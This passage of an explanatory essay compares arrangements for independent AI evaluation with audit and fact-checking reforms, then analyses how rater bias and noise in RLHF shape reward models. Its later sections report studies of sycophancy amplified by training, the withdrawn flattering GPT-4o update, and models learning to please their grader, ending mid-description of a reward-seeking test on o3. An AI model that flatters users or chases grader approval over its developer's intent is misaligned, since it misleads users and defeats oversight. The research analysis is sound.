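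The table compares the conditions with two of the current arrangements and with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Question | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The company, from independent organisations |
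| Who pays? | A common pool | METR raises substantial funding of its own | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing and workspace | Payment cannot depend on findings, and funding must survive bad ones |
| What may the evaluator see? | The plant's emissions | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team sees | A few models and selected tests and records | What senior staff doing similar work see |
| Who decides what the public learns? | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | The evaluator, subject to narrow, temporary redactions |
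| Must anyone act on a finding? | The regulator can penalise the plant | No | No, but a board committee gets the full report | No, but evaluators can go directly to the board |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting the access and editorial control conditions. Transluce's terms fall short on both. OpenAI can ask to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the signatories would allow, and the ban on results about internal-only models has no stated time limit. Transluce does better than Accenture on payment, and its right to publish refused requests meets an important part of the transparency condition.

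### Which faults remain

Transluce's refusal of payment addresses one of the faults that Duflo and colleagues found, but it does not remove the fear of losing the client. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore finish its first report while the terms of the next assessment may still depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Its position is similar to that of a Gujarat auditor hoping for another year's work, except that the reward is access instead of a fee. OpenAI would greatly reduce this pressure by committing to the second assessment before the first report appears.

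Under all current arrangements, the developer still chooses the evaluator. There are too few specialists for a full lottery, but an independent body could choose among those qualified for a particular question. It could also pay evaluators from a common pool, so that an evaluator who angered one company could still get work at another. The Forum's signatories ask for funding that continues after unflattering findings, but they do not specify who should provide it or select the evaluators.

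There are also no backchecks. OpenAI's four assessors will work mostly on different questions, so comparing their reports will not show whether any of them was too lenient. In a backcheck, a second team would rescore a random sample of the first team's transcripts without knowing the original scores. This could expose careless work or a steady tendency to excuse bad behaviour, though it would not settle whether a model is safe, for the reason Cotra gives. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

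The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because a regulator could act on an honest report. Nobody is similarly obliged to act on METR's or Transluce's findings, and even the Forum's conditions go no further than giving evaluators direct access to the board. The pressure on a developer therefore comes mostly from publication, so redactions and delays do more harm than they would if a regulator received the full report.

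OpenAI has used a procedure that falls between a binding verdict and mere advice. Before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, outside assessors reviewed its method for estimating the worst harm someone could cause by retraining the models. OpenAI changed parts of the method in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A developer could do the same for every embedded evaluation and publish its reply before releasing the model, while the evaluators' objections could still affect the decision.

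## Bias in judges and the belief that judges are biased

Even with good contract terms, a judge's own opinions can bias their decisions. A fact-checker who dislikes a party may treat its politicians harshly without being paid to, and an evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous test result as a warning. This bias can affect which cases a judge examines or which verdicts they give. It differs from strictness, which applies to all sides equally. *Perceived bias* is the belief, right or wrong, that a judge favours one side. Surveys of trust can't measure actual bias, because people may distrust a fair judge or trust a biased one.

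### Why unequal verdicts prove little

Suppose a fact-checker publishes verdicts on 100 statements from each of two parties, and rates 60 of Party A's statements false but only 30 of Party B's. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

- **Different conduct.** The fact-checker picked statements at random and judged them all correctly. Party A makes false statements twice as often.
- **Slanted choice.** Both parties make false statements 30% of the time. But among Party A's statements, the fact-checker was 3.5 times as likely to pick a false one as a true one. Every published verdict is still correct.
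- **Slanted verdicts.** Both parties make false statements 30% of the time and the fact-checker picked at random, but wrongly rated 30 of Party A's 70 true statements false.

Other judges could check for slanted verdicts by rating the same 200 statements without knowing who made them. If they also found 60 and 30 false, the original verdicts were probably fair. That would leave the first two explanations. Telling those apart requires a random sample of everything the parties said, including statements the fact-checker ignored.

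The same problem arises when an evaluator reports more serious concerns about one company's AI models than about another's. The evaluator may be biased, or the first company's models may be more dangerous.

### Attempts to measure slant

Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, studied about 35,000 articles that three American and three Indian fact-checkers published between 2018 and 2023. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, list the politicians and parties in each article and label whether the article helped their image, hurt it or did neither. The neutrality score is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative labels, divided by the total. A politician with 10 positive, 40 negative and 50 neutral labels would score −0.3.

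| Fact-checker | Overall score | Score for one prominent politician | Negative portrayal of one party relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (US) | −0.10 | Trump: −0.48 | Republicans about 4 times Democrats |
| Snopes (US) | −0.28 | Trump: −0.61 | Republicans about 7 times Democrats |
| Check Your Fact (US) | −0.12 | Trump: −0.48 | Republicans about 6 times Democrats |
| Alt News (India) | −0.28 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.28 | Congress about 0.8 times the BJP |
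| Boom (India) | −0.19 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.07 | Congress about 0.4 times the BJP |
| OpIndia (India) | −0.25 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.66 | Congress about 34 times the BJP |

Singh and colleagues treat zero as neutral because they expect a neutral organisation to praise and criticise politicians equally. That expectation is reasonable only if politicians behave equally well. Organisations that mostly debunk false claims will tend to make the people behind those claims look bad, so a negative average is unsurprising. The score also mixes politicians who spread falsehoods with politicians who are the victims of them. Debunking a false rumour about a president helps that president's image, which may be why heads of state mostly scored zero or higher.

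Comparing fact-checkers in the same country is more informative, because the politicians' conduct is the same for all of them. The three American organisations portrayed Trump about equally badly, including Check Your Fact, which the conservative news site The Daily Caller founded. A left-wing slant would not easily explain that. In India, OpIndia portrayed Congress far more negatively than its rival, while Boom did the opposite. At least one of them must therefore be slanted in which claims it chooses or how it presents them, though the scores can't show which. The choice of claims probably matters a great deal, because Singh and colleagues found that organisations wrote about nearly the same politicians but often about different claims.

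Altuncu and colleagues ran the text of every report in their collection of checks from 39 organisations through politicalBiasBERT, a language model trained to classify writing as left, centre or right. They scored each report's most likely label as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged the scores for each organisation. More organisations leaned left than right, though a significant number leaned right. They describe the scores as "not decisive" and limited by the model's accuracy.

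The classifier analyses a report's wording, so its results can't show whether the verdict was correct. A report that quotes a partisan rumour at length might also be classified as sharing the rumour's slant. Models of this type usually process about 400 words at a time, and the average report was 537 words long, so the model may have missed the end of many reports.

Altuncu and colleagues also cite a study of 313 fact-checks by the Spanish organisation Newtral, which included interviews with Newtral's staff. The study attributed apparent bias to journalistic decisions and flexible use of the rules rather than a systematic slant. But people are not always aware of their own slant, and flexible rules leave room for it.

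### Holding the claim fixed

A cleaner test would give judges the same claim under different speakers' names. If fact-checkers rated the claim more harshly when they thought a Republican had made it, the name would be the only possible cause. This test is difficult to run with professional fact-checkers, who would discover the real speaker as soon as they began their research. It would be easier with AI outputs, because a researcher could show raters the same answer under two developers' names.

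Researchers can instead hold the claims fixed and vary the politics of the people rating them. *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics* (Stray and Sneider, 2025) describes an MIT study that found little difference between the ratings of professional fact-checkers and those of politically balanced groups of ordinary people, as did an earlier study. Allen and colleagues' balanced crowds also came close to matching professionals.

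These results are good evidence against a large slant in verdicts. They provide little evidence about slant in the choice of claims, because the researchers chose which claims the groups rated. A balanced group's average rating can also hide disagreement between the two halves of the group.

Stray and Sneider cite research that found more misinformation on the American right. Such findings can be circular, because fact-checkers' own verdicts often define what counts as misinformation. But politically balanced groups largely agree with those verdicts, so a difference in conduct probably explains at least part of the gap between the parties.

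### Who distrusts fact-checkers

Fair verdicts did not earn fact-checkers equal trust from both parties. *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers ...* (Walker and Gottfried, 2019) described a Pew Research Center survey from early 2019 in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side. Among all Americans, 48% thought so and 50% said fact-checkers dealt fairly with all sides. More Americans (72%) thought news organisations tended to favour one side, but the partisan gap was smaller (89% of Republicans against 57% of Democrats).

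Surveys from around the time of Meta's 2025 decision asked a different question, whether people wanted fact-checking. Researchers writing in The Hill asked nearly 1,000 people that January about labeling posts "false information" when independent fact-checkers had judged them false. Support was 83% overall and 63% among Republicans. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* reports that 63% of adults found it acceptable for independent fact-checkers to verify posts about public health. Horne and Craig (2025), in *Despite Meta Ending Its Third-Party Fact-Checking Program ...*, reached a similar conclusion.

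If Republicans' opinion of fact-checkers had not changed since 2019, at least 33% of them must have both suspected favouritism and supported the labels (70% + 63% − 100%). These views are compatible, because someone can want fact-checking and still think the current fact-checkers are biased. The wording of the question in The Hill's survey probably also raised support, because the proposal it described included links to sources with verifiably correct information, which is hard to oppose.

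The most recent figures concern factual information in general. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, found that 39% were very likely to consider information factual if it came from a nonpartisan source, compared with 19% if federal agencies had verified it and 17% if the media had.

Trust also depends on who controls the institution. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. In between, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The agencies' work may also have changed, but a change in its quality is unlikely to explain why trust rose in one party and fell in the other.

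### How Meta ended its programme

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a system like Community Notes. Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that they were biased in choosing which claims to check. PolitiFact's editor-in-chief objected that neither man gave examples or data. Sanders (2025) quotes both men in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*.

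Both executives also presented the change as a return to free expression. Sanders replied that fact-checkers could not remove posts and that Meta had designed the notices and penalties. Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, also said that Meta set its own rules, as PolitiFact reported. Stray and Sneider describe how the work was divided:

1. Meta's systems flagged suspicious posts, using signals such as user feedback and how fast a post spread.
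2. Fact-checkers chose which of these posts to check and published their verdicts.
3. Meta decided whether to add a warning, limit a post's reach or, in some cases, remove it.

Meta was therefore responsible for every removal and for choosing some of the cases. The fact-checkers still had influence, because their verdicts could reduce a post's audience by more than half. But the platforms themselves made some of the most controversial decisions. Facebook, for example, suppressed the theory that Covid came from a laboratory, and later reversed that policy.

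Distrust may not have been Meta's main reason. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Poynter that she had seen no sign that Meta was unhappy with the programme but many signs of political pressure. Stray and Sneider note that Meta agreed that same month to pay about $25 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* describes the decision as deal-making between industrial and political leaders, not policy-making.

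The programme was also small and slow. In January 2020, American fact-checkers completed only 302 checks of Facebook content. PolitiFact did 54 of them, 9 within a day of the post and 23 within a week. Meta could have paid for more checks, but more staff would not necessarily have made each check faster.

When Meta announced the change, it applied only to the United States. Reporters' Lab still described the American programme as ended in its 2026 census. Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025) reports that platforms have largely replaced fact-checking with policing by users, and that TikTok planned to test a similar feature called Footnotes.

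Meta dropped the programme without offering evidence of frequent errors, and the outside evidence on its accuracy was mostly favourable. Warning labels also had majority support, even among Republicans, in the month Meta dropped them. A gate lasts only as long as the people who control it want to keep it, whether distrust was Meta's reason for ending the programme or only an excuse.

### Suspicion of AI evaluators

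AI evaluators now face similar complaints. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR.

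The Trump administration's criticism goes beyond METR. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described groups linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the comparison with fact-checking directly, likening AI evaluators to the people who once worked against online disinformation, whom it accuses of censorship. Its case rests largely on the evaluators' past jobs, donors and political opinions.

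In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a more careful critic from outside that camp, examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found that many share donors, board members and former employers. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assessed those companies.

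METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It adds on its website that it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also argue that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluate their models.

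These answers address direct payment better than shared outlook. METR's donors and staff may have similar assumptions about AI even though it is independent of company money, but that would not show that its verdicts are wrong. Most of the complaints are about relationships and beliefs, not particular findings.

The complaints also predict opposite errors. METR should produce false passes if it is too close to AI companies, and false stops if it exaggerates the danger. An evaluator could conceivably do both, by exaggerating the risk from AI in general while trusting one company too much. A backcheck could test for favouritism if somebody first removed from METR's transcripts the developer's name and anything else that identified the model. Testing for exaggeration would require a backcheck team that includes people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

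Government evaluators would also be suspected of bias. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at a US government centre for AI safety, meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Trust in federal agencies changed sharply between 2024 and 2026, so a federal evaluator might gain one party's confidence and lose the other's at every change of government.

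Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. This would remove the suspicion that judges are friendly to the company they review, but a competitor gains from a harsh verdict, and few companies would show their best models to a rival.

So far, AI developers have not abandoned outside evaluation as Meta did. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more access in the weeks after the administration's attacks. But that access is voluntary, and the White House prefers to let the industry police itself. A company that wanted less scrutiny could use the complaints to justify replacing a demanding evaluator with a more agreeable one.

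### Testing the remedies

In AP-NORC's poll, 71% of adults said that an explanation of how information was gathered was very important to whether they considered it factual. Stray and Sneider also cite an experiment in which people on both sides of politics trusted community notes, which give an explanation, more than simple warnings. But different people wrote the notes and the warnings, so the explanation may not account for all of the extra trust. PolitiFact has long published its evidence without gaining the trust of most Republicans. Publishing reasons is still worthwhile because it lets critics find actual mistakes. AI evaluators will find it harder to publish their reasons when developers redact the evidence.

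**Politically mixed judges.** Stray and Sneider argue that fact-checkers should have visibly hired conservatives. They cite a 2023 study in which fact-checks were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from a political opponent. For example, if 10 in 100 backfired when they came from the reader's own side, about 15 would when they came from an opponent. Since politically balanced groups mostly agree with professionals, such hiring might raise trust without changing many verdicts, but nobody has shown that it would.

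Meta's partners at various times included the conservative *Weekly Standard* and The Daily Caller. Including them drew criticism from the left and did not settle the complaints from the right. But both were separate organisations, so Stray and Sneider's proposal to mix people within one team remains largely untested.

Embedding several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks, would help fill gaps in knowledge, but it would do less to counter a shared outlook if the organisations have donors and former colleagues in common. A company could include a specialist who doubts the case for catastrophic risk, and should test that person on known cases like any other judge.

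Judges with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves. Under METR's policy, staff should write down possible conflicts and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The question is sensible, but an outside panel's answer would be more convincing than one from METR's own staff.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says that the employment check in the Forum's own independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. The first three gaps would be easy to close, but strict rules on family, friends and former colleagues might exclude many of the most knowledgeable people in such a small field. Disclosure is a reasonable minimum for weaker ties, and evaluators should update their disclosures because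 conflicts can arise after the work begins.

Appeals can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Suppose a gate blocks 100 outputs, of which 90 are dangerous and 10 are harmless, and every block leads to an appeal. If the appeal panel reverses 80% of the wrong blocks and 10% of the correct ones, it releases 8 harmless outputs and 9 dangerous ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm from releasing the 9 dangerous outputs compares with the harm from keeping the 8 harmless ones blocked.

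Appeals also tend to be one-sided, because a developer will challenge a finding that its model is dangerous but has no reason to challenge one that it is safe. A fair system would let others, such as a second evaluator or an employee who knows of missing evidence, appeal a finding of safety. It would also review some decisions at random, so that corrections don't go mostly to the people with the most lawyers.

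### When to act on a complaint

A complaint of bias is most useful when it identifies something other people can check, such as a wrong verdict, an undisclosed tie or a rule that treats two sides differently. Meta could have tested Kaplan's complaint about the choice of claims by drawing a random sample of the posts its systems flagged, asking a balanced group which ones deserved a check, and comparing the answers with what fact-checkers chose. If it had found a slant, it could have kept the programme and assigned some posts to fact-checkers at random.

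Changing verdicts to make the totals look balanced does more harm. In the example with two parties, suppose the first explanation is right, so that 60 of Party A's statements and 30 of Party B's really are false. A fact-checker who wanted to appear neutral could rate 45 of each party's statements false by passing 15 false statements from Party A and condemning 15 true ones from Party B. This would make 30 of the 200 verdicts wrong, when all had been correct. Party B would then have good reason to complain, and both parties would have learned that complaining can change verdicts.

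An evaluator accused of exaggerating danger could make the mistake of softening its next report or criticizing a rival company for balance. It would do better to have people who don't know about the complaint rescore the disputed cases, and to publish the result even if it supports the critics. If the rescoring reveals errors, the evaluator should change its method and apply the new one to every developer. If it reveals none, the evaluator may still have good reason to explain itself better or bring in judges its critics trust, but not to change the verdict.

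## What unreliable judgments do when they train a model

An evaluator who misjudges a model can publish a correction, but a wrong training label is harder to fix because a reward model learns from it and then scores answers that no person reads. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences that a reward model learns, without reversing them. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer do more harm, because training pushes the language model towards whatever raters wrongly reward.

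### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard procedure appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a more recent version of the first steps, which they used to build an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. There are five steps:

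1. The developer hires and instructs raters. OpenAI tested candidates on how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences, and ended up with a team of about 40. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. This gate decides whose judgments count.
2. Raters compare answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. For HelpSteer3, three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and briefly explained why. This gate decides which answer wins.
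3. The developer filters the labels. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This gate decides which verdicts enter training.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the remaining labels.
5. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels, so predictions of human verdicts had replaced the verdicts themselves.

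A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both explain how to build a bomb, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns only that it is the better of the two. HelpSteer3's raters could say that neither answer was valid, but Wang and colleagues then removed the pair. A reward also has no meaning on its own, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A developer who wants to block answers below a certain reward must therefore set the threshold by testing the reward model on answers known to be dangerous or harmless.

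### How often raters agree

Early studies found modest agreement between raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, compared with 25% for guessing. For choices between two answers, where guessing gives 50%, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between raters, and InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

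Raters can agree at these rates and still make many errors. If two raters each independently got a fifth of the comparisons wrong, they would agree on 68% of them.

Newer datasets report much higher agreement, partly because of filtering. HelpSteer3 has a kappa of 0.89, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily, but the filter keeps only the three closest ratings for each pair. Suppose five people rate a pair −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the dataset shows near-perfect agreement on a three-to-two vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the same statistic from unfiltered ratings and got 0.39 for HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3's predecessor, and 0.27 for MultiPref.

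In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students re-rate 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. Kappa was 0.43 for direct comparisons. Dropping the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements raised it to 0.72. The higher figure is accurate for the remaining pairs, but the discarded ones may include many in which people dispute what counts as harm.

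People also disagree with themselves. The students compared the two answers and also scored each one separately, but their scores implied the same choice as their comparison only 60% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The sample is small, but a person who got a random fifth of comparisons wrong each time would also repeat 68% of their choices.

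### Random mistakes shrink the reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, so if raters choose A in a share *s* of comparisons, the inferred gap in reward is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).

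Suppose 90% of people truly prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20. If a random 20% of labels are flipped, A receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the votes, and the inferred gap falls to 1.05. The loss is larger when people are closer to unanimous:

| People who truly prefer A | True gap | Votes for A after 20% of labels flip | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
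| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

A still wins in every row, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly if it has enough labels. But A can't receive more than 80% of the votes, which limits the gap inferred from direct comparisons to 1.39. An answer that nearly everyone rejects as dangerous therefore gets almost the same penalty as one that a tenth of people would accept.

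Collecting more labels makes the 74% estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 90%. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the 90% by calculating (0.74 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.90. This correction assumes every label is equally likely to flip. Raters probably make more mistakes on long or difficult answers, so a single correction would be too strong for some comparisons and too weak for others.

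### Training amplifies a steady bias

Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A broken link looks like evidence to anyone who doesn't click on it, so this mistake always favours answers that appear to have sources. Training a model on such choices would reward it for inventing links.

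Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that politely agrees over one that corrects the mistake. The inferred gap is 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of raters who prefer that answer is about 50% to 69% with 100 labels and 59% to 61% with 10,000, so the extra data only makes the wrong conclusion more certain.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on human judgments can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, each answer's original chance is multiplied by e^(β × reward), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

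In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5. If the original model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time, this modest lean among raters raises agreement to 39% when β is 1, 77% when it is 5, and 96% when it is 10. A developer could compensate for random flips by roughly doubling β, because 2.20 is about twice 1.05, but that would also strengthen every steady bias in the data.

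Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a correct one, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave endorsement the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsement had scored higher and less common on the rest.

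On most questions, the reward models gave higher scores to truthful answers. The researchers also told the model to agree or disagree when generating the 128 answers, so its ordinary answers might score differently. But they correctly predicted the direction of the change for both groups of questions from the reward gap alone.

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that false beliefs are a worse problem when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Having different people write and judge would be a simple test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by shifts in the raters' own state.

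A developer that knows about a bias can also subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at its original 30%. This requires reliably detecting such agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through what it includes or leaves out.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's view that these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

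Some expert testers noticed that the model behaved oddly, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025) quotes the company's informal name for such tests, "vibe checks". The users who rated answers far outnumbered the experts, but adding judges does not help if most of them enjoy flattery.

### Split votes that look unanimous

Many disagreements between raters are neither random mistakes nor biases. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. They read samples of these and identified ten sources of disagreement. A single comparison can have several:

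| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors in the answers contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements. Most of the rest were about taste or unclear requests, but in MultiPref many concerned safety or how to refuse. For example, raters disagreed about an answer that described "acceptable" ways to physically discipline a pet.

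The usual practice is to reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote produce the same label and the reward model cannot tell them apart. Training on every individual vote should help in theory, but it did not in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They measured how well each reward model could separate seriously divided pairs from the others. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

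The Bradley-Terry formula also loses information, however many votes it gets. The inferred gap between answers A and B is 0 if every rater is indifferent, but also if half of them consider A dangerous and the other half consider B uselessly cautious. A safety team would want to know about that disagreement.

AI judges had the same fault. An AI judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided comparisons and in 73% of those where people agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge usually preferred compliance. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses AI judges. In 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply, and the judge preferred the answer that complied every time. A developer that chose models by such a test would favour false passes wherever people disagreed.

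Combining votes doesn't always produce consistent labels either. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety labels from demographically diverse raters contradicted each other, and that existing methods of combining the labels did not remove the contradictions. They also found that the combined labels erased differences linked to combinations of traits, such as gender together with ethnicity.

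Majority votes can contradict each other by forming a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank answers A, B and C from safest to most dangerous. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of raters consider A safer than B, two thirds B safer than C, and two thirds C safer than A. No set of rewards can match all three majorities. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards, just as it would if the raters had no preference.

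### Ratings without a stable opinion

Zhang and colleagues assume that raters mostly mean what they say. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, question this. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of response:

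- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but has to choose something.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot, and that may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when a rater does not read the answer.

One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. This breakdown covers only cases already known to be inconsistent, and it depended on the researchers' own reading.

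Wording also affected judgments of harm. The PluriHarms dataset contains two requests, phrased in different technical language, for ways to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels while defeating its safety systems. One rater scored them 100 and 0 for harm. The group's average scores also differed, at 80 and 65.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the paper's appendix, which simulates panels of five, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may count both sets of flips, in which case removing the inconsistent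 raters flipped fewer verdicts than reported.

The flips do not show which verdicts were right, and the consistency filter could remove some of the most careful raters. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within one subject, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who gives 95 to a request for self-harm methods and 10 to a worried parent's question would tend to look inconsistent, although both scores make sense, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm would look very consistent.

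It also makes the gate stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. A developer who wants to block more requests can lower the harm limit from 50 to 40, which is easier to explain and reverse.

### Learning to please the grader

Training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval rather than the behaviour the scores were meant to encourage. The 2019 paper on human preferences warned that models have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

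Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its developer or its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows the grader.

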